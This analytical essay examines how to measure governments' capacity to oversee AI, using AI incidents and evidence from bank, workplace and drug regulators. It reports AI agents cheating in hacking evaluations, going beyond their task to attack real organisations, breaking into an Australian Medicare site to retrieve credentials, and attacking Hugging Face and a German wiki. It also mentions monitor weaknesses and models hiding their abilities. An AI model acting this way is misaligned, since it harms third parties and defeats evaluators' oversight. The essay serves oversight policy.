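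Counting reports also rewards short tests. AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured ability and how fast AI appears to be advancing. An evaluator that sets low limits can therefore publish more results while missing more dangers. AISI also found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Catching this takes hours of reading records of what the agent did, which does not increase the number of reports.

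A test that finds no flaw is hard to interpret. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a model has a serious flaw, and the team would find it with probability *d*. After a clean result, the probability that the flaw is there is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If *p* is 50%, a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw to 9% when the team finds 90% of such flaws, but only to 44% when it finds 20%. Both teams would report finding no flaws, so evaluators should also report how often they find deliberately planted ones. AISI has tried something similar in an exercise that compared ten ways of detecting models that hide their abilities.

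### AISI's testing incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) provides evidence of operational competence, which none of the six indicators measures. In July 2026, AISI ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

Parts of the response were good. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI contacted the people affected, published an account, and said it planned to have METR review the incident. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, and the alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had built a system to watch the exercise as it ran. AISI had deliberately left internet access open, and mistakes in some instructions made the intended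 solution look impossible. It acknowledged that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved.

AISI produced less while it fixed the problems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most testing about two months later, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. The share of releases it tested may well have fallen during the pause, and a careless evaluator that carried on would have scored higher on that measure. It would help to also report how long an incident went undetected, which was about three days in this case, and how long it took to contain once detected, which was about an hour. These figures are useful only if oversight bodies publish their failures, because one that hides them will look safer than AISI.

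### Separating skill from access

A very small team with deep access can find real gaps. In October 2026, METR published a review of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks on the review and found several weaknesses. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. The AI Office's safety unit has about 20 times as many people. The review can't show whether the two researchers succeeded because they were unusually good or because OpenAI gave them deep access.

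An experiment could separate the two explanations. A government team and a team from the developer would get the same unreleased model, the same number of hours and the same computing budget. The developer's team should not have worked on that model before. They would search separately, and outside experts would remove duplicates and decide which flaws were real. Some members of each team would have only the access that outside evaluators normally get, while others would also see internal documents and logs. The results might look like this invented example:

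| Flaws found | Normal outside access | Full internal access |
|---|---|---|
| Government team | 7 | 12 |
| Developer's team | 9 | 14 |

In ordinary conditions, the government team would find seven flaws and the developer's team would find 14. Full access would close the gap by five flaws, and the remaining two would reflect a difference in skill. A gap of two could easily be luck, so the organisers would need to repeat the exercise with several models.

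The overlap between the teams would also help to estimate what both had missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. If the teams with full access find *a* and *b* flaws, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

*N* = (*a* × *b*) / *m*

If one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 14, and eight appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 14 / 8 = 21. The teams found 18 different flaws between them, so about three remain undiscovered. The true total is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones.

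Developers might not volunteer for a contest that could embarrass them, and a developer that did volunteer could enter a weak team to make the government's team look good. The embedded evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act would make the contest easier to arrange.

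## Real incidents as tests of capacity

Real incidents test a government's capacity without anyone's agreement, whereas developers can decline to take part in a staged contest. When a model turns out to be dangerous, or an AI agent breaks into a computer system, evaluators can see from the record whether officials noticed, understood what had happened and acted.

Comparing incidents requires recording the same things each time. One is who knew first, whether the developer, the victim, a journalist or the government. Another is the time to technical understanding, which runs from when any official first hears of the event until government staff can explain it without relying on the developer's word. A third is the time to action, which is measured from the same starting point. The record has to name the action, because fixing a security flaw in a server can take hours and passing a law can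 take years.

Each delay also needs a cause. A practical way to find it is to ask which single change would have removed the delay.

| Cause of delay | What would have removed it |
|---|---|
| Missing skill | Better or more experts, with the same information |
| Missing access | The same experts, with the model or its logs |
| Missing authority | A legal duty on the developer to report, hand something over or stop |
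| Poor coordination | An official learning what a colleague already knew |

### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it withheld the model from the public but gave it to more than 40 companies and organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic knew about the model first, as the developer will with almost any new model, but governments differed in how quickly they could examine Mythos for themselves.

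| Government | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Days after 7 April | The White House sets up a task force, and financial officials call in the heads of banks |
| United States | 21 April | The National Security Agency (NSA) is using Mythos, but the main civilian cyber agency has no access |
| United States | June | An executive order sets up classified tests of models' hacking ability |
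| Britain | 13 April | AISI publishes its test results |
| Britain | 28 April | The technology secretary says many countries want to learn from AISI |
| EU | June | The Commission answers a parliamentary question prompted by Mythos |
| EU | 2 August | The AI Office gains the power to demand access to models |

The American response was fast but improvised. The government formed a task force within days, which counts as a short time to action, but with a plan it would not have needed to create a new group to respond. IFP described the government as largely unprepared, despite more than a year of warnings that models were approaching this level of hacking ability.

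Access to Mythos was also uneven. Two weeks after the announcement, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had received only a briefing from Anthropic on what the model could do, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CAISI was reportedly testing the model by then. The NSA was using it too, even though its parent agency, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The national cyber director was among the officials negotiating access for more civilian agencies.

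CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director had told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like". A better-staffed agency might have pursued access sooner, but Axios could not establish whether the turmoil had slowed CISA. Access and coordination are the clearer causes, since other parts of the government had the model. IFP used the episode to argue for a larger CAISI budget. A larger budget might have helped CAISI pass on its findings, but it would not have given CISA the model.

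As far as the public record shows, Britain was the first government to reach its own technical understanding of Mythos. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told reporters that AISI's results had drawn interest abroad (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). AISI had the staff to test the model and a developer willing to share it, but it could not have stopped Anthropic from selling Mythos to everyone.

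The EU was in the opposite position, with legal powers due to take effect but little sign of model access. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. According to Pisonero Hernández, Henna Virkkunen replied with the AI Office's staff numbers and said that compliance with requests for information and, where necessary, model access would become mandatory in August. By then Anthropic had also offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission's own cybersecurity unit.

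Virkkunen could answer only half of Müller's question with a headcount. To answer the other half, she could have named the last model the Office's staff had tested and described what they found.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research spending on medicines for skin conditions. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent ran commands on the Medicare site and retrieved internal files. OpenAI has said that the agent did not reach any individual's records.

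The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Some other accounts date the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in America.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the site | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
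| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the site | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the security flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
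| 29 September | The government has ordered a review of outdated systems | 102 |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations | 144 |

The prime minister's office learned of the breach after 92 days, and OpenAI told no one in the government for the first 83. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for about the first 54 days. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, a search it began after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. It then knew for 29 days before telling the Australian government. A law requiring notice within three days, for example, would have removed most of those 29 days but would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to find the breach.

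Services Australia could in principle have detected the breach, which happened on its own server, so some of the 83 days may reflect a failure of skill or monitoring. But the intrusion may have looked like ordinary traffic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) summarises an analysis by the news site The Record, which found that the website's own code sent guests' queries to a part of the server that required no login. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was still unclear whether the event was a hack. OpenAI later said the agent had run commands and retrieved credentials, which goes well beyond what The Record examined.

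Staff worked quickly once they saw the email. They began to check the flaw on Monday 14 September, confirmed it the next day, and were already strengthening the site's security. The later delays look like coordination problems. OpenAI had sent its notice to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. The notice included an offer of a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia took 12 days to ask for details. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the case nine days after the email, although its staff might have recognised what was unusual about it. The institute also had experienced partners to call, because it had signed an agreement with AISI in May to share research and evaluation methods.

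The general risk was already known. On 24 July, seven weeks before OpenAI's email, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had published a notice about the Hugging Face attack. If an official had asked OpenAI that day whether its agents had touched Australian systems, the company might have searched earlier.

The first notice was also incomplete. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, but its public account later that month said the agent had retrieved some. A government that relied on the email would have misjudged what it needed to secure. The time to technical understanding should therefore be measured until officials can explain the event themselves, not until the developer's explanation arrives.

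The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It found that the government had designed and tested its procedures well for malicious cyberattacks, but not for identifying and responding to novel incidents of this kind. Officials were unsure how new the event was, so they did not consider its wider consequences early.

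The procedures had worked differently in an ordinary case, the theft of data on about 12.9 million Australians from the prescription company MediSecure. The National Office of Cyber Security learned of the theft in May 2024 and coordinated the government's response for over four months, according to Home Affairs' *MediSecure Cyber Security Incident*. The office was among those that heard about the Medicare breach only after nine days.

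The agencies involved helped review their own performance. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate among those that ran the review with the prime minister's department. Because the review was partly a self-assessment, its praise for existing procedures deserves more caution than its criticism of them. The emails and messages, which a senator had to request, are better evidence of what officials did.

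### Expertise, access and legal power

The two episodes show that a public body can have skilled staff, access to a model and legal power over the model's developer in almost any combination.

| Body and date | Expertise | Access | Power to compel access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, April 2026 | Large technical staff | Tested Mythos | None |
| CISA, April 2026 | Cyber specialists, after heavy staff losses | A briefing, but no model | None |
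| AI Office, April 2026 | A safety unit with many cyber specialists | None reported | From August |
| Services Australia, September 2026 | Able to confirm the flaw | Its own server, but only OpenAI's account of the agent | None |

More staff would not have filled the gaps in the last two columns. The Ada Lovelace Institute made this argument about Britain in a July 2026 report, which credited AISI with world-class technical capacity but argued that it still depended on companies' voluntary cooperation and had no connection to regulators who could act on its findings. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for a model's release and intervene when someone identifies harm.

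There is a serious case for keeping the arrangement voluntary. In April AISI tested Mythos without any legal powers, while the AI Office, whose powers were still four months away, does not appear to have tested it. Companies can voluntarily share unreleased models and informal advice that no statute lists, and they may share less if disclosures could lead to penalties. Negotiated access can also change as fast as the technology does. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, has defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) credits AISI with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developers, which is another reason not to antagonise them.

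But Mythos was an easy case for voluntary testing, because Anthropic had already decided the model was dangerous and wanted others to examine it. A developer that disagreed with AISI about the danger, or was hurrying to beat a competitor, would have less reason to cooperate. OpenAI's month of silence over Medicare shows that a company can delay voluntary disclosure when the news is embarrassing.

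A British law would not solve every access problem either. Parliament could ban the sale of an untested model in Britain, but it could not make an American company defy the US government. The White House, not the developers, caused AISI's 17-day loss of early access in the autumn. American export controls had also forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models for a time (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament*, 2026).

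The best approach is probably to keep early testing cooperative while making incident reports compulsory. The Australian review comes close to this, calling cooperation with companies the foundation of the country's approach, because developers know most about their models, but wanting it backed by requirements for prompt and detailed reporting. The government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents rapidly, while Australia's AI Safety Institute would do the assessments. The regulator would then have the legal power and the institute the expertise, so the two would have to work together better than agencies did in September. The plan also needs skilled professionals, and the head of the Australian Computer Society asked "Where are those people in the plan?" in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's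 Medicare breach* (2026).

### Few cases, hindsight and luck

Two incidents are too few to rank governments. A government that handles half of all incidents well has a one in four chance of handling two in a row well. *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the Medicare breach as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, so there is also little to compare it with.

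Researchers can study only the incidents that somebody discovers and reveals. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, only after Reuters exposed it. Sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said that OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face attack until well after others contained it. A government that never detects an intrusion has no recorded delay, so a careless government can have a better record than one that searches thoroughly.

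Hindsight makes missed warnings look more obvious than they were. Checking a tip-off inbox once a day seems negligent after it receives an email about a rogue agent, but many such tips turn out to be minor or wrong. A fair reviewer would look at all the messages staff received that week and ask whether this one stood out.

The harm a delay causes depends partly on luck. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor, but the same 92-day delay could have been disastrous if the agent had reached a hospital's systems. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos gave CISA time that a public release would not have. Tests of capacity should therefore give more weight to response times than to the harm that followed.

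### What planned exercises could add

In an exercise, officials respond to a fictional crisis while observers record what they do and when. Organisers can repeat a scenario in several agencies and change one condition at a time to separate the causes of delay. Suppose 20 agencies receive the same fictional notice about a rogue agent, and ten of them also receive the agent's full logs. If the typical agency takes two days to understand the event with the logs and nine without them, the lack of logs accounts for about seven days of delay. To test coordination, an organiser could send a notice to a public inbox without warning and measure how long the notice takes to reach the national AI institute.

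No government appears to have published measured results from an AI crisis exercise. CISA came fairly close in June 2024, when it held what it called the first federal tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, with more than 50 experts from agencies and companies. After a second exercise that September, it published a guide to sharing information voluntarily, but not a record of how quickly participants had reacted. In 2025 RAND published lessons from an exercise in which players acted as senior American officials facing cyberattacks by AI agents that nobody controlled. The players' choices depended heavily on who they believed was responsible. This suggests governments need people who can trace an attack quickly, but it does not show how quickly any real agency could do so.

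Exercises are also imperfect tests, because people behave differently when they know that nothing is at stake and organisers test only what they can imagine. Australia's procedures had passed tests designed around malicious attackers, then struggled with an agent that was trying to answer a question about skin medicines. Governments can also ignore the results. Exercise Cygnus, a British rehearsal for a flu pandemic in 2016, showed that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. The government did not publish the report until October 2020, several months into a real one.

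## Whether better-resourced regulators oversee better

Counting an oversight body's staff or money is only worthwhile if better-resourced bodies oversee better. Economists and political scientists have tested this on regulators of banks, workplaces and medicines. The best studies find that more supervision reduces risky lending and injuries, but the regulators they covered could all make companies change their practices.

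### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing heavily inspected companies with lightly inspected ones tends to give the wrong answer about whether more inspection helps, because regulators send inspectors to the companies with problems. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) found that the banks the Federal Reserve rated as riskiest received two to three times as many hours of supervision as highly rated ones.

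Suppose a regulator sends one inspector to a safe factory that has two accidents a year, and four inspectors to a dangerous one that would have ten without them. If the four inspectors prevent two accidents, the dangerous factory still has eight. It has four times as many inspectors as the safe factory and four times as many accidents, so a simple comparison makes the inspectors look useless or even harmful.

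Following the same companies over time creates other problems, two of which the economist David Levine described to Congress in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). Injury rates usually fall soon after a sudden rise, so an inspector who arrives after a bad accident may get credit for an improvement that would have happened anyway. Inspectors also make companies keep better records, which can raise reported injury rates. Reported rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled in the late 1980s after the federal safety agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. An AI regulator that starts to enforce incident reporting should expect reported incidents to rise, even if models are getting safer.

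Researchers therefore look for cases in which supervision changed for reasons that had nothing to do with how risky the companies were.

### The office that moved to Dallas

In September 1983, the Federal Home Loan Bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach. It supervised savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mostly to home buyers. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. That left only two field supervisors for almost 500 associations.

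Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treated the move as a natural experiment. They looked at federally chartered associations, which followed the same rules everywhere, and compared changes in this district with changes elsewhere. If *R* is the average share of assets in risky property investments, the estimated effect is

(*R*ₐfter − *R*before, in the district) − (*R*ₐfter − *R*before, elsewhere)

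The subtraction removes anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a change in national law.

| Outcome | Associations in the district, relative to those elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Risky property investments, as a share of assets | 3.5 to 5 percentage points higher on average, and over 7 points by the end of 1985 |
| Growth in assets | 15% to 21% more |
| Reported capital, as a share of assets | 0.2 to 0.4 points higher |
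| Core capital, as a share of assets | About 1 point lower |
| Cost of a failure, as a share of the failed association's assets | 30 to 48 points higher |

The two rows on capital matter most for anyone who relies on companies' own reports. Associations used accounting devices to make their capital look larger while the amount actually available to absorb losses shrank, so an official who read only their filings would have thought the associations were getting safer.

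Evidence from Arkansas and from commercial banks weighs against the main rival explanation, the oil boom and bust in Texas and Louisiana. Associations in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district. Similar commercial banks in the Dallas district, which had different supervisors, showed no such increase in risk-taking. The associations' extra risk-taking also stopped growing in 1986, when other districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations.

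Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused about 24 additional failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. This estimate is less certain than the results on lending because they calculated it by applying failure patterns from other districts to the extra risk.

The study covers a case where supervision almost stopped for two years, so it cannot show whether an agency with 100 supervisors would do better with 120. The skills of the people who left also mattered, because supervisors could judge the quality of loans and press a board to fix problems, while a separate group of federal examiners checked the associations' accounts but could not demand corrections. Examinations also fell by 28%, so the study does not fully separate the effect of losing supervisors from the effect of fewer examinations. But even a district that had kept every examiner would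 have had hardly anyone to act on their reports.

### Smaller differences in supervision

Hirtle and her colleagues studied smaller differences in supervision. Each of the 12 regional Reserve Banks supervises the banking groups in its own district and pays most attention to the largest. In 2014, the largest group in the St Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A $26 billion group ranked first in St Louis but would have ranked far lower in New York, because of district boundaries drawn a century earlier.

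The researchers matched groups that ranked near the top of their district with similar groups in other districts that did not. The top-ranked groups received more than twice the hours of supervision that their size, complexity and riskiness would predict. Their share of bad loans was 15% to 25% lower, and their earnings were steadier. The researchers estimate that 20% more hours of supervision reduced the volatility of earnings by 9% to 10%. The top-ranked groups were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

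This is closer to the choice a legislature faces when it considers a larger budget, but it is weaker evidence than the Dallas study, because a group that dominates its region may be safer for other reasons, such as having less competition. The researchers also could not observe how good the supervision was or what supervisors did with the extra time.

Other economists have found no link between a regulator's resources and how strict it is. Agarwal and colleagues (2014) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors take turns examining. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, but Kandrac and Schlusche note that the number of examiners did not explain how lenient a regulator was. A regulator with more supervisors may therefore find more problems without becoming more willing to penalise them.

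### Random inspections of workplaces

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some of the firms it inspected in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012, *Science*; summarised in Levine's testimony) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, and the improvement lasted at least five years.

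The researchers detected no harm to jobs or sales, but the study was too small to rule it out. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on sales ran from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* was not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn firms for inspection and had to choose the comparison firms themselves. The US Department of Labor's review therefore rated the paper's causal evidence as "moderate".

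*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later study by the same economists, examined a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. The economists calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many by choosing workplaces better. Better targeting may therefore prevent as many injuries as doubling the number of inspections, but a regulator's staff count or budget would not show how well it chooses.

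### Staffing and speed

Most research on drug regulators measures how fast they work. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith analysed 843 applications to the FDA between 1977 and 2000 in *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), and found that reviews took 3.3 months less for every 100 additional staff. They concluded that the number of reviewers mattered far more than who paid them. Many people credited the faster reviews to the fees the FDA began charging companies in 1992, but staffing had already been growing rapidly for about five years by then, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003).

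The political scientist Mary Olson reached a different conclusion in 2004. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) compares the two studies. Olson found that the fee system cut review times by 34% even after she allowed for the extra resources, perhaps because it came with deadlines. The disagreement is hard to settle with data from one agency, because there are 843 applications but only 24 years of staffing levels, and much else changed in those years.

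The reduction of 3.3 months per 100 staff also cannot hold at every staffing level. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* reports that the FDA's median review time was down to 9.9 months after 2012. At that rate, another 300 staff would have reduced it to zero.

Faster reviews are not necessarily better. Of the 15 studies that Forrest and colleagues reviewed, ten used speed as a main outcome. One of them, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), also followed drugs after approval. It found that FDA decisions piled up just before the agency's deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious safety warning and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons, though the second figure is imprecise because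 few drugs are withdrawn. This suggests that adding staff and deadlines together can speed up an agency while making its rushed decisions worse.

Staffing and speed are also linked at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews other agencies' draft rules for the president. *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* (Bolton, Potter and Thrower, 2016) examined more than 22,000 reviews and found that they took longer when the office was short of staff and overworked, and that presidents then had more trouble speeding up their own priorities.

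Very small regulators are the most exposed to a single vacancy. The Caribbean's shared medicines regulator had one full-time technical officer in 2017, and the post was empty from December 2017 until March 2018. *An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process for medicines* shows that the median time to approve a medicine rose from 57.5 days in 2017 to 148 in 2018, although a change in the kinds of applications may explain part of the increase. A team at CAISI with one biologist could have the same problem.

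### Data protection authorities

Europe's data protection authorities look like a good test, because they enforce the same law with very different budgets. When the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed their staff for a 2024 report, most said their authority lacked people and money. Many said handling complaints left little time for their own investigations. These are self-reports from authorities that would like larger budgets, but they are specific about which work suffers.

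Fines are a poor way to test whether better-funded regulators oversee better, because they mostly reflect where technology companies are based. In 2021 Luxembourg's data protection authority, which had only a few dozen staff, fined Amazon €746 million, then the largest penalty under the GDPR. Germany's authorities employed far more people and had imposed nothing comparable. The main reason for the difference is that the authority where a company has its European headquarters leads the case, and Amazon's headquarters are in Luxembourg.

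Counting a regulator's decisions doesn't account for how difficult its cases are. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported in 2021 that Spain's data protection authority produced ten times as many draft decisions as Ireland's on a smaller budget. But Ireland leads the cases against Meta and Google, and those cases are larger and more fiercely contested than most Spanish ones.

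Ireland's €1.2 billion fine on Meta in 2023 is more informative because other authorities could see the same case file. The Irish regulator had not proposed a fine. Its counterparts objected, and the board on which they all sit ordered it to impose one. Ireland had enough staff to investigate and establish the violation, so more staff would probably not have changed its view on the penalty.

### Measuring an agency's skill directly

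All of these studies measure staff, hours or inspections. Political scientists have also tried to measure skill itself, usually by asking officials or by analysing personnel records.

*Elite Perceptions of Agency Ideology and Workforce Skill* (Richardson, Clinton and Lewis 2018) estimates how skilled agencies' workforces are from a 2014 survey of senior American officials. Some of the officials were asked to rate the workforces of various agencies from 1 ("not at all skilled") to 5 ("very skilled"). Some people give higher marks than others, so the paper uses a statistical model that estimates each rater's habits along with each agency's skill. The model also gives more weight to officials who have worked with the agency they are rating. It is related to the method CAISI used to compare DeepSeek's models with American ones.

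The result was scores for 159 agencies, with the Federal Reserve and the National Institutes of Health near the top and the Transportation Security Administration near the bottom. Asking people outside an agency avoids some of the bias in self-assessments, but raters may be repeating the agency's reputation. Scores can also reflect an agency's results. If officials mark an agency down after a scandal, its low score can't be treated as a predictor of that scandal.

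The researchers compared their ratings of how liberal or conservative each agency was with other measures. The ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with ratings by outside experts, but only 0.48 with a measure based on employees' political donations. The article has no such check for its skill ratings, which are the ones that matter here. Small agencies are also harder to rate. The researchers left five agencies, including the National Credit Union Administration, off their chart of skill because the estimates were too imprecise. GAO later found that agency's guidance on AI too limited. Few officials outside the Commerce Department have worked with CAISI, so its score would probably be imprecise too.

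*Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* (Bednar, 2025) measures agencies' policymaking expertise and experience using more than 115 million personnel records, which do not depend on anyone's opinion. Across more than 5,000 attempts to write new rules, agencies with low capacity were less likely to finish, and having more control over such an agency did not help the president.

But this is again a correlation. *Presidential Investment in the Administrative State* (2023) reports that officials perceive more investment in capacity at agencies that share the president's views or handle the president's priorities. Those agencies may finish more rules because the White House supports them. Bednar adjusts for presidential priorities, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Finishing a rule also doesn't show that the rule is good.

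### Well-staffed regulators that failed

The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight had about 200 staff to supervise two American mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. That is around 100 people per company, more than the OCC had at JPMorgan. In July 2008 its director described both companies as adequately capitalised, but the government had to take them over in September. A 1992 law had set their minimum capital below what banks had to hold against the same mortgages, and the regulator could not have changed that by hiring more examiners.

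The Securities and Exchange Commission had about 3,500 employees when Bernard Madoff's investment fraud collapsed in December 2008. Its inspector general found that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had examined or investigated his business several times, but had never confirmed with an independent party that his trades took place. The agency had enough people to make that check, but those it assigned either did not know to do it or did not follow it through.

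An agency's leaders can also overrule its skilled staff. Forrest and colleagues describe how the head of the FDA's drug centre overruled her scientific reviewers in 2016 to approve eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. She had cited concern that rejecting it could threaten the manufacturer's finances. Silicon Valley Bank failed even though its supervisors had already found many of its problems. The FAA's engineers could not question a change to the 737 MAX because they did not know about it.

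These cases are consistent with the studies of banks and workplaces, which measure averages. Supervision can reduce bad loans across hundreds of banks and still miss the failure that matters most. Famous failures are also a biased sample, since nobody holds an inquiry when supervisors keep a bank out of trouble. But the cases show that a regulator with plenty of staff can still fail because of its legal powers, methods or leaders.

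### What carries over to AI

The bank and workplace results apply better to the AI Office than to AISI or CAISI. California's inspectors could issue fines, and bank supervisors could restrict a bank that ignored them. The AI Office has comparable powers, but when AISI finds a flaw, the developer decides whether to fix it. Developers often do, so extra staff at AISI probably still reduce risk, but nobody has measured by how much.

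Bank supervisors had also ranked loans by risk years before the Dallas office moved. Before 1980, federal rules required savings associations to hold capital of 3% against ordinary home loans and 7% or 8% against the property loans that later ruined many of them. AI evaluators have no equally reliable ranking of which test results are most worrying, so an extra evaluator may have to spend much of their time on research.

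A third difference is that bad loans and injuries are common enough to count. Large banks rarely fail, so Hirtle and her colleagues used loan losses and volatile earnings instead. The nearest equivalents in AI are measures such as the hours it takes to break a model's safeguards. Bad loans are known to precede bank failures, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to check the AI measures against.

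The evidence on speed applies more directly to AI, because testing a model before release is a review with a deadline. An understaffed evaluator will take longer or, if the developer can release the model after 30 days regardless, check less. The FDA's experience suggests watching for reduced checking by comparing models cleared in the last few days before the deadline with those cleared earlier.

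None of these studies covers an AI oversight body, and a comparable study would be difficult today because there are few such bodies and the oldest is three years old. AISI lost early access to American models for 17 days. Like the move to Dallas, this was a sudden loss of capacity that the agency did not cause, but it was far too short to show up in developers' behaviour. The American job cuts of 2025 were larger, but they were not random, since agencies that officials perceived as liberal were more likely to lose staff.

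A regulator could produce better evidence by randomly choosing which models to examine more thoroughly, but with so few models released, a trial would be slow. If 30% of releases normally led to a serious incident within a year and thorough testing halved that rate, a trial would need about 118 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 12 releases a year, that would take almost 20 years.

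Individual safeguards are more numerous. A regulator could list every safeguard in each new model, closely examine a random half, and have an outside team attack all of them six months later. If the examined half held up better, the examinations probably helped. The trial would understate the benefit if the developer also applied what it learned to the other half.
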